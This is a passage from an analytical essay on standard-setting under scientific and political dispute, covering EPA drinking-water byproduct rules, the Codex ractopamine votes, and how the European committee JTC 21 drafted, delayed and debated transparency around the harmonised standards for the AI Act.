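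EPA ultimately kept the limits the same instead of halving them, but changed how companies had to measure. The Virginia Department of Health's *Disinfectant & Disinfection Byproducts Rules (Stage 1 & 2)* lists the main changes. Companies had to use monitoring data to choose their sampling points, and some first had to study their pipe networks to find suitable ones. Each point had to meet the limit by itself. The rule also covered systems that buy treated water from another supplier.

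The change could matter a great deal to people whose water is worse than the rest of the town's. If a system has four sampling points with annual averages of 50, 60, 70 and 120 micrograms, its overall average is 75, which is under the limit of 80, so it passes the first-stage rule. It fails the second-stage rule because one neighbourhood's water averages 120.

Ten years of research therefore helped shift the argument from how low the limit should be to where it should apply. This was progress, but it did not settle the dispute about cancer. EPA's *Notice of a Public Meeting To Discuss Research* (2004) announced another discussion of recent studies for January 2005, nearly 12 years after the first agreement in principle.

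The participants seem to have been satisfied. AMWA, an association of large water utilities, later joined two other organisations and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, in asking EPA to negotiate the next revision in the same way. They said the earlier negotiations had protected public health and avoided drawn-out litigation.

### Ractopamine at the Codex Alimentarius Commission

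The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies created in 1963, sets international food standards. It normally decides by consensus, but in July 2012 it voted on how much ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner, could remain in meat. The proposed limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Codex does not decide whether farmers may use a drug (UN News, 2012).

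A Codex limit can still put pressure on countries that ban a drug. According to Food Safety News' *Codex Votes 69-67 to Advance Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*, the World Trade Organization is much more likely to rule against a country whose policy is stricter than a Codex limit. Exporters such as the United States wanted the ractopamine limits partly for this reason. The Codex limits were stricter than the American ones, which allowed 30 micrograms in beef and 50 in pork.

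Official scientific assessments backed the supporters' position. eFeedLink (2012) reports that a joint expert committee of the two UN agencies had assessed ractopamine in 2004, 2006 and 2010, the last time using data from China. The committee found that residues at the proposed levels would not affect human health. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) describes the scientific issues as resolved, except for a limit for lung tissue, and attributes the opposition mainly to "non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns".

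The European Union opposed international limits on ractopamine partly because of possible risks to human health, according to eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012). In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority had judged the key study of the drug's effects on the human heart, which involved only six men, too small to establish a safe intake. So there was a dispute about what could be concluded from the data. But the EU also banned growth promoters as a matter of policy, and a larger study probably would not have changed its vote.

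Three years of discussion didn't bring the sides closer. In 2011 a group of mediators tried to find a compromise, and the EU complained that they had not always been transparent or neutral. In the debate that followed, delegates repeated their positions from the year before, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2011). *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) reports that the United States then asked for a vote. Delegates voted 64 to 54 to hold a secret ballot on whether to vote on the limits. In that ballot only 59 supported holding the vote, too few for it to go ahead.

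In 2012 Ghana requested a vote on the ractopamine limits, and the EU asked for it to be secret. The Commission agreed to a secret ballot by 92 votes to 41. It then decided by 68 to 64 to vote on the limits, and adopted them by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. The votes in favour were 50.7 per cent of those cast, far short of what ISO or ANSI would require. In a statement reprinted in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the EU complained that a single vote had decided the matter. The margin was two votes, but one delegation changing sides would have produced a tie.

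Each side claimed to be defending Codex's principles. An American feed industry association declared that science had prevailed, according to All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012). The EU said that a standard must be universally accepted to apply universally. The United States, although it had won, told the meeting that votes should remain a rare exception.

Codex's procedural manual partly supports both sides. It requires standards to rest on sound scientific analysis, but it also lets the Commission consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. These factors must not affect the scientific assessment, and Codex should generally consider only those that can be accepted worldwide. The supporters could argue that European consumers' dislike of growth promoters cannot be accepted worldwide, but that is harder to argue when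 China, Russia and India also object and nearly half of those voting are against.

The manual also provides for this sort of deadlock. Countries that agree on the necessary level of health protection but differ about other considerations may decline to accept a standard without preventing its adoption. In the American view, the EU should have done this. But the EU did not accept that the health question was settled, and declining the standard would not have protected it from a trade complaint.

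The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations, and the EU kept its ban on ractopamine and on meat from treated animals. *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (Agence Europe, 2012) reports that EU agriculture ministers deplored the decision in October. The vote changed the international standard and perhaps the likely outcome of a future trade case, but it does not seem to have changed anyone's opinion of the drug.

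### When more evidence ends a dispute

Neither the water committee nor Codex resolved its disagreement about health, but the water committee succeeded because it found a decision that did not depend on doing so. Its members could bargain over treatment, monitoring and timing as well as the limit, and they could try again in a second stage. Codex delegates had much less to trade. They could debate how low to set the limit, but even a lower limit would not satisfy a country that wanted no ractopamine in its meat.

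The two groups also faced different consequences if they failed to agree. EPA was going to regulate by-products anyway, so a water company that walked out would still have faced a rule, probably one it had done less to shape. Opponents of ractopamine could get what they wanted just by preventing a decision. More evidence was useful to the water companies because favourable data might spare them a stricter limit. It offered the EU very little, since the EU already had the best result it could hope for.

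Two other disputes at the 2012 Codex meeting support this explanation. The Commission had been holding limits for rBST, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, since 1995. Opponents raised animal health, animal welfare and possible antibiotic resistance, and the Commission ordered an updated scientific review. A review might help resolve the question of antibiotic resistance, but it could not determine whether animal welfare belongs in a food standard.

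The other dispute concerned zilpaterol, another growth promoter. The EU and others opposed even asking the expert committee to assess it. They said an assessment would waste money because the EU would block consensus whatever the experts found. The United States replied that nobody should judge a substance before it was assessed. It had a point, because other countries might have been undecided. But the EU had at least been honest about its position, so nobody had to pretend that the experts' report would settle the matter. The Commission took legal advice and put zilpaterol on the list. In 2023 it adopted limits for that drug too, again by a vote.

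Before a committee pays for a study, it can check fairly cheaply whether the results could help settle the dispute. It can ask each party to write down which results would change its position, and in which direction. If the parties name different thresholds, the study may well narrow the dispute even if it doesn't end it. If one party can't name any such result, the committee should probably spend the money on something else and start negotiating about the risk.

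## How the European committee wrote standards for the AI Act

JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, had to settle disputes of this kind under a legal deadline. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems were due to comply with the AI Act from August 2026, and the committee was writing standards to show them how. By that month, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of these standards, on quality management, and the EU had postponed the deadline.

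### Two requests and two deadlines

The European Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, about fourteen months before the AI Act appeared in the *Official Journal*. CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to adopt them, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat to officials from the member states. The drafters therefore began with a bill that legislators were still amending, and had only nine months with the final text before the deadline. Starting early made sense because European standards usually take a long time, but the drafters probably had to redo some early work.

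In 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the finished law and set a new deadline of August 2026, the same month the high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if the committee had met that deadline, the Commission would still have had to assess and cite the standards, leaving companies no time to apply them before the duties took effect.

The committee planned five main standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the law). The trustworthiness standard has two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other on accuracy and robustness. Further standards cover datasets, bias and computer vision.

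### Why the drafting took so long

In its presentation, the secretariat gave several reasons for the delay. The standards were highly technical and the first of their kind. Building consensus among so many stakeholders took time. The work had also attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard.

The last reason points to a difficulty with expert input in a new field. The committee needed both knowledge of machine learning and skill in drafting standards, and in 2023 probably few people had both. A machine-learning researcher may know how a model fails but still write a requirement that no assessor can apply, and an experienced standards drafter may write a clear requirement for a useless test.

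The secretariat shortened administrative steps and added staff and other resources. It also asked national standards bodies to support their new experts and to make sure that comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus, presumably because some earlier comments had fallen short.

Adam Leon Smith, who took part in the work, writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that hundreds of experts from 35 countries were working in several groups. He calls this the largest and most inclusive committee structure that anyone in the standards community has seen, and says the delay did not surprise many of the people involved.

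In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with it. At that point it did not plan to write common specifications, because it valued the technical knowledge and consensus that standard-setting brings. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

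None of these explanations identifies the technical questions members disagreed about. The secretariat says only that there were "substantive technical discussions". It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay came from disputes over evidence, how much from disputes over wording, and how much from the number of participants.

### The Commission's review of February 2025

Two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards. They came from its digital department and its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. The Commission often relies on outside consultants for such checks, but it decided to use its own staff for the AI standards, including for the final review. It says that when it relied on consultants, it often discovered problems only after a standard was finished and ready for citation.

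The officials worked from a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the consultants' use. The European Commission lists the main criteria:

- A standard must be consistent with EU law, and must not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably.
- Its wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Its tests must be appropriate and reproducible, so that compliance is objectively verifiable.
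- Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, rather than the competence or resources of the company.

A requirement to "test accuracy using suitable data", for example, would fail on clarity. The drafters could fix this by specifying how to draw the sample, how large it must be and which errors to count. Two laboratories that followed the new clause should then get about the same result.

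A checklist like this catches vague tests better than wrong ones, because laboratories can consistently reproduce the results of a test that misses a hazard. The word "appropriate" covers wrong tests in principle, but the reviewers need to know the science well enough to recognize them.

Some of the criteria are also hard to satisfy together. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard that leaves no room for arbitrary choices has to specify that level, which is hard to do without interpreting the law. The criterion about products is hard to apply to a quality management standard, which mostly covers how a company organises its work.

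The Commission found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they fitted together. Related standards can easily fail to fit together when separate groups write them. For instance, one group might treat human oversight as a way to reduce risk, while another sets requirements for oversight itself. If they disagree about when a person must be able to stop the system, a company could meet one standard and fail the other.

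The Commission says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the drafters have followed the rules and the text meets the law. This limit is hard to keep to in practice. When officials tell a committee that its accuracy test lacks detail, the committee has to change the test, knowing that the same officials will later decide whether to cite the standard.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's requirements

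The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It cited "foundational differences" in the understanding of risk and in the purpose of the management system. The committee could have saved a lot of time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard on quality management.

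The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation considers in relation to its own objectives. Suppose a company's hiring software unfairly marks down applicants who stammer. If few of them find out and no customer complains, the effect on the company's objectives may be small, but the harm to the applicants is no smaller. However, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their systems affect individuals and society, so the difference is smaller than the two definitions suggest.

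BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and found nothing in the international standard on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or a strategy for complying with the Act. Article 17 also requires a company to verify and validate each AI system and to monitor it after sale. ISO/IEC 42001 instead sets requirements for the company's processes, lets it choose which controls to apply, and deals with how well the organisation performs.

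CEN and CENELEC still held an enquiry, which ran until 12 February 2026, on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), published for people following the committee's work, notes that CEN and CENELEC do not intend the standard to support the AI Act. A small company could easily pay for certification to a European standard on AI management and then find that this gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act.

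The Commission's ruling did not exclude all international standards. The committee is also relying on ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard whose development ISO and IEC are leading. If the Commission approves the standard, it should cover at least part of the Act's record-keeping requirements.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the committee was clearly going to miss its second deadline too. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes.

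The first was a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. It would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Commenting on a nearly finished text gives the other experts less control than drafting it, particularly if the small group has already rejected their approach.

Under the second change, CEN and CENELEC would publish a draft without a formal vote if the national bodies approved it at the public enquiry stage. They would hold the comments for the next version, which the committee would begin preparing immediately after publication.

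The decision coincided with a wider conflict in the committee. Smith reports heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He sees a tension between meeting the August 2026 deadline and producing technically sound standards with broad support.

Skipping the formal vote makes it harder for anyone with a good technical objection to ensure that the draft is corrected. Suppose a national body likes a draft but has found that one of its tests gives unreliable results. Normally, it could approve the draft at the enquiry, explain the fault and check the corrected text before the formal vote. Under the October measure, approval may lead to publication with the fault uncorrected, and companies could rely on the faulty test once the Commission cited the standard. The national body therefore has a reason to vote against a draft that it mostly supports.

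CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary and keep the process open. They point out that the working groups still see every draft and all national members and stakeholders can still take part in the enquiry. They also say they made the decision in consultation with the EU-funded stakeholder organisations and other institutional partners.

This is a reasonable defence of the small drafting group, since hundreds of people cannot write a sentence together and those outside the group can still object. It is a less convincing defence of holding back the comments, because people can report a fault during an open enquiry but may have to wait for the next edition to see it corrected. Publishing a flawed standard on time could still be better than publishing none, if companies would otherwise invent weaker tests of their own. That depends on how serious the flaw is, and the October measure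 does not distinguish between small flaws and dangerous ones.

### How EN 18286 failed and then passed

The quality management standard, prEN 18286, was the first draft to reach an enquiry. (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard and becomes "EN" on adoption.) The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after its due date, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18286*. National bodies could vote and comment. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment, including the trade union confederation and Equinet, a network of bodies that promote equality.

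The draft standard prEN 18286 failed its enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC reports that it fell short on both the number of national members in favour and the vote weighted by population, so neither a few large countries nor many small ones blocked it alone. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments.

ETUC does not report how each country voted or why. The October measures may have contributed to the result, because they gave national bodies that wanted changes a reason to vote no, but the draft may simply have been unpopular.

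The project editor proposed an answer to every comment. Members who disagreed with an answer could ask the working group to reconsider it, and the group set aside five days in London in early March to examine these requests. Discussing all 1,288 comments in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each, so some filtering was unavoidable. But this method gives the editor considerable influence, because a sound comment that the editor rejects is dropped unless somebody has the time and confidence to challenge the rejection.

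Because the enquiry had failed, the draft could not take the new shortcut and needed a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*), a few weeks before the second deadline. Despite the failed enquiry, EN 18286 was the only standard to meet that deadline. Correcting the rejected draft and voting again took less than six months, which weakens the case for publishing first and correcting later.

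The European consumer organisation ANEC welcomed the standard after it passed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability. ANEC's support is some evidence that the final text did not simply suit industry, although ANEC is not an independent judge of a standard it helped write.

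The Commission cited EN 18286 in the *Official Journal* through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which applied from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that providers who implement it are presumed to conform with Article 17.

The presumption does not cover how the system behaves. A standard of this kind can require a provider of medical software, for example, to have a procedure for testing accuracy and someone responsible for carrying it out, but it does not limit how many tumours the software may miss. The committee began with the subject its members could agree on without setting any such limit, and it still needed two votes.

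### The standards that were not ready

EN 18286 was apparently still the only AI Act standard cited in the *Official Journal* at the beginning of December 2026. The others were at various stages in February 2026, when ETUC described each draft in detail, and some have probably advanced since.

| Draft | Subject | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Finished in December 2025 and with the Commission before enquiry; a revised scope was awaiting approval |
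| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission before enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission before enquiry |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Still under revision; due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Still under revision; due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | At enquiry until 10 February |

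The drafts on bias and datasets could not realistically have met the August deadline, because they were due to reach the Commission only in June and then had to go through a public enquiry.

These drafts deal with harder questions than the quality management standard does. The risk management draft sets out how to decide whether a company's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk, including risk to fundamental rights, and more evidence alone cannot settle what level is acceptable.

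The bias standard covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. It addresses both unrepresentative data and bias from the algorithm's design. The datasets standard defines metrics for qualities such as completeness and representativeness. Measuring representativeness requires deciding whom the data should represent, since a set of medical images might match one hospital's patients well but the population of Europe poorly.

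The working groups were moving quickly by this time. The editor's answers to comments on the first part of the trustworthiness standard went out in December, and members had until 4 January to ask for reconsideration. The group then met on 7 and 9 January. A large company could assign several people to read the answers over the Christmas holidays, but a charity with one volunteer might well have missed the deadline.

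Each of these drafts also had to go to the Commission before the public enquiry. That should prevent some late rejections, but it also means that national bodies and the public first comment on a text that officials have already influenced.

### What the EU did to the deadlines

In July 2026, with most of the standards unfinished, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI so that standards and other support could be put in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, for high-risk uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and border management. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU law.

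The postponement probably helps small companies most, since they depend most on finished standards. But the Act covers high-risk systems already in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that a company launches in mid-2027 and leaves largely unchanged could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from its first day. Mondaq considers it unclear whether systems operated by public authorities get the same delay.

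The postponement gave the committee more time, but it also changed its members' incentives. When the duties were about to begin, a company that disliked a draft had to weigh its objections against the risk of having no standard. That pressure has eased, but it should return as December 2027 approaches, unless companies expect another postponement.

### The Commission's plan for faster standards

The Commission had announced in January 2025 that it would revise the rules for European standard-setting generally. European Commission (2025) gives delays as one of the main reasons. The resulting October 2026 proposal would set binding deadlines for standards the Commission requests. According to Eunews, officials could follow progress in real time through performance indicators and a digital platform, and the Commission estimates that businesses would save €300 million a year.

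CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 about three years and two months after the first request, which was faster than the four-year average the Commission is aiming for but fifteen months after the original deadline. A four-year average would also have missed the AI Act's timetable, which allowed 23 months for a set of standards that nobody had written before. Legislators could avoid part of the problem by setting the compliance date after the standards are ready.

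The proposal would also let companies use interim results of the drafting process to help show conformity before a standard is finished. Prompt Media (2026), a Romanian news service, reports that the aim is to get new technology onto the market sooner while drafting continues. The Commission would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under defined conditions. A new Expert Centre on European Standardisation would provide what The Brussels Times calls "strategic steering" and coordinate standards with other EU policies.

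Interim results could be quite useful for AI. A provider could start applying a stable method for measuring bias while the committee was still arguing about acceptable levels, and experience with the method might improve the final text. But companies could also start relying on a draft before it was good enough to use. If they had been allowed to rely on prEN 18286 when it went to enquiry, they would have been following a text that the national bodies rejected three months later. The EU would then have had to decide whether those companies could keep using it. One safeguard would be to accept interim results only after a successful enquiry and to require companies to move to the final version by a fixed date.

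SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, objects to the proposal for a different reason. In a statement published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), it warns that the proposal risks reducing the role of smaller firms to supporting EU legislation, when standards also matter for their competitiveness. Binding deadlines could add to these firms' difficulties, because a faster timetable means more meetings and shorter periods for comment, and a firm with ten employees can rarely spare an engineer to attend or to respond in time.

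## Who takes part and what the public can see

Openness means that anyone a standard will affect can take part or comment, though a ten-person firm with the right to join a standards committee may be unable to spare an engineer. Balance means that no single interest, such as the large AI developers, can dominate the work. Participation is effective when participants can understand the discussion, keep up with it and have a realistic chance of changing the text.

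A committee can have one of these qualities without the others. A committee that accepts every applicant is open, but it is unbalanced if 40 of its 50 members come from large companies because few others can afford to attend. If a regulator invites ten developers, ten customers and ten consumer advocates and turns everyone else away, the committee is balanced but closed. And if those consumer advocates are volunteers who only have time to read a summary of each draft, they will have much less influence than the other groups, despite having the same number of seats.

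### Capping interests or encouraging them

ANSI's Essential Requirements, the American rules, define balance largely by numbers. By default, no interest category may supply more than a third of the voting members on a safety standard, or a majority on any other standard. The organisation running the committee must consider at least three categories: producers, users and people with a general interest. If 15 producers want votes on a safety standard, the committee needs at least 30 other voting members.

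The cap is somewhat flexible because ANSI can approve a different formula, and a committee that misses the target only has to try to recruit from the missing categories. The cap's effect also depends on how the committee defines its categories. For example, a bank that buys software to assess loans is a user and its supplier is a producer, but both may want the cheapest possible test.

EU law requires the standards organisations to encourage and facilitate the participation of small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups, but it doesn't set what share of participants each group should make up. The request for AI standards also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation", as the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026.

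This duty requires only an effort, so the organisations could fulfil it while companies filled most of the seats. But it covers effective participation, which a cap on companies' share of the experts would not. Such a cap would also fit poorly with the European system. National standards bodies cast the votes, so limiting companies' share of the experts in JTC 21 would not change who decides how Germany or France votes.

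### Paying for the public's representatives

The EU funds four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing. According to the European Commission, all four follow the work of JTC 21, some more closely than others.

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | Leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
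| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all the working groups | €1.37 million |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | Appears to monitor the work without taking an active part in technical discussions | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups | €366,000 |

These grants cover standardisation in every field, so only part of each goes to AI. If a full-time specialist cost €120,000 a year, ETUC's grant would pay for about three people to cover AI, machinery, protective equipment and everything else that affects workers. A large AI developer could easily afford to assign three people to JTC 21 alone.

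The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system found that EU money mostly offsets what the four organisations spend on taking part. Their costs include attending meetings, coordinating their members and reporting to the Commission. But it also found that the organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of staying involved, the way standards bodies govern themselves, and a lack of standardisation skills. More money would help with the cost, but the lack of skills would take longer to fix.

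The four organisations also think that fragmented participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe. This follows fairly directly from the voting system. ANEC can change the result of a vote only by persuading national bodies, and in many countries it may have no well-prepared ally.

A small organisation can have more influence than its share of the membership suggests. SBS leads the group that produced EN 18286, the first standard the Commission cited under the AI Act. A working group's leader is supposed to be neutral about the standard's content, but can still make sure small firms get time to speak and respond.

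### How many members work for companies?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, examined the membership of JTC 21 for a report it was finishing in December 2024. It concluded that companies dominated the committee and that large technology firms in particular were overrepresented. The European Commission, however, cites a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025, which asked about the experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

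Both conclusions could be correct, depending partly on how each count treats consultants. Suppose a committee has 100 experts: 42 company employees, 18 consultants, 16 academics, 12 officials and 12 people from civil society. If an outside researcher groups the consultants with the companies, business accounts for 60 per cent of the members. If the consultants describe themselves as independent, 58 per cent of the members count as coming from outside business.

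A consultant might advise an AI developer one month and a government the next, so neither label is always right. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients, which would let readers decide for themselves. The Ombudsman asked the Commission how many members represented industry and how many private consultancies. The Commission replied that it had no official statistics, and its summary of the survey does not mention consultants.

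Uneven response rates could produce the same reversal even if everyone agreed on the labels. With all 18 consultants counted as business, the hypothetical committee has 60 business members and 40 others. If 40 per cent of the business members and 75 per cent of the others answer the questionnaire, the survey gets 24 answers from business and 30 from everyone else. Business then appears to be a minority, with 44 per cent of the answers. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, but the Commission does not report the response rate.

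A researcher counting from outside also has a sampling problem. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' affiliations, so the researcher has to piece them together from sources such as professional profiles and company announcements, where employees who advertise their standards work are easier to find than officials who do not. The two counts may also cover different people, because the questionnaire concerned the working groups, and hundreds of experts were taking part by then.

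Even if the Commission's figure is right, it does not show that the committee is balanced. The figure combines four kinds of participant and compares them with companies, although a trade union and a government ministry may want quite different rules. In the hypothetical committee, company employees hold 42 per cent of the seats, which would exceed ANSI's default limit for a safety standard even if every consultant were counted as independent.

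A headcount also gives equal weight to someone who attends twice a year and someone who writes half the text. It doesn't show who wrote the six delayed drafts that CEN and CENELEC gave to a small drafting group in October 2025.

The Commission uses a survey to answer a complaint about secrecy, but the public cannot check the survey because its results are on CEN and CENELEC's online platform, which requires a personal login. Publishing the questionnaire, the number of people who received it and the answers by category would be the easiest way to settle the argument.

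### From public law to public drafting

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to ensure that the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and its working documents became public. It also wanted societal interests to be better represented. The argument for publication is based largely on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

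The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from an Irish dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court could do so only if the standard counted as EU law, and it ruled that the standard did, even though a private organisation had written it. The Court also referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of that organisation's work.

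The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned two non-profit groups that had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, but the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them because they formed part of the law, which people must be able to read.

Corporate Europe Observatory goes further and argues that if a cited standard is law and the public is entitled to read it, the public should also be able to see who wrote it and how. That does not automatically follow, because a right to read a law is not a right to attend every meeting where it was drafted. In some countries, for example, judges make law but deliberate in private.

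The better argument concerns the choices that drafters make. When the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry in September 2025, she wrote that the AI standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* contains her letter and questions. Suppose a standard limits how often hiring software may wrongly reject qualified women. An outsider can read the limit but cannot tell whether the committee chose it because of new evidence or because the software's suppliers objected to a stricter one.

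### The Commission's defence of confidentiality

The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once its reference appears in the *Official Journal*, so a draft has no legal effect and the 2024 judgment does not apply to it. The Commission said the same of minutes, agendas and experts' contributions. It added that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so it would have to refuse any request for them.

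This is a plausible reading of the judgment, but it means that people can demand to read a standard only once it is law, after the committee has finished writing it. The Commission answers that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. That lets outsiders see the draft, but not the alternatives the working group rejected or its reasons for rejecting them.

The commercial argument for secrecy is much stronger for drafts than for names. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, and a free draft that closely resembled the final version could reduce their sales. Disclosing which companies employed the people who wrote a standard would not. The argument has some force for minutes, which may quote the draft, but the committee could remove those passages.

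The Commission had earlier said that it could not share the minutes and participant lists widely because of copyright and personal data. Privacy is a fair concern for individual volunteers but a weaker one for people who attend on behalf of an employer. The committee could also publish how many seats each organisation fills without naming anyone.

Another obstacle is that the Commission, which monitors the committee, says it does not have the information. Its digital department told Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2025 that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Five officials from the AI Office, and a few others, can log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents, but the list of members there shows only which national body appointed each expert.

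Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the participating organisations. The committee also presents a code of conduct at the start of each meeting. It lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal the speaker's identity or affiliation without consent. Rules like this can help an engineer admit that her company's product fails a test, but they also make it harder for anyone to discover that three people who spoke against the test worked for the same company.

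CEN and CENELEC say they have made unusual efforts to inform the public about the AI standards. JTC 21 has its own website, and ETUC coordinates a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. The newsletter gives outsiders useful news about drafts and deadlines but does not show how the committee reached its decisions.

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that such a rule would exclude every AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. It also argues that companies belong on the committee because they will be the main users of the standards. Both are reasonable objections to banning people with conflicts, but not to requiring them to disclose those conflicts, which would let an engineer from an AI company keep her seat.

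### How the Ombudsman's inquiry ended

The Commission first told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's judgments. In its reply to her, the Commission said the quotation was incomplete and accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. It still maintained that the organisations' structure and procedures were internal matters.

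In her letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho said the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the work and tried to include more people, but she thought important questions about transparency remained. She noted that the Court, in its 2024 judgment, had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require the disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards organisations.

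In February the Commission told Anjinho that it had not yet cited any standard under the AI Act. That argument became less useful while the inquiry continued, because the Commission cited EN 18286 in October and announced it on the 19th, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. On the Commission's own reasoning, that standard is now part of EU law, but the discussions that produced it remain confidential.

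The outcome of the inquiry, case 1974/2025/MIK, came on 27 November 2026. Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request concerned what the Commission should ensure the standards organisations do, which implies that she did not accept their procedures as a purely internal matter.

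The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, but EU institutions usually do. They followed her proposals in 89 per cent of cases and her suggestions in 78 per cent, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). These figures cover all complaints, including many that an institution can resolve by answering a letter. Changing how CEN and CENELEC work would be harder, because the Commission would need the cooperation of private organisations whose members earn money from the standards.

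The Commission could start with its own standardisation requests. Its AI request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report on participation, and in a future request it could ask for the number of experts by type of employer, with consultants counted separately. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the current rules, and legislators could go further by using it to make disclosure a condition of writing harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC would probably object to publishing minutes, but they would have weaker grounds for objecting to a table of affiliations.

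### Does composition change the text?

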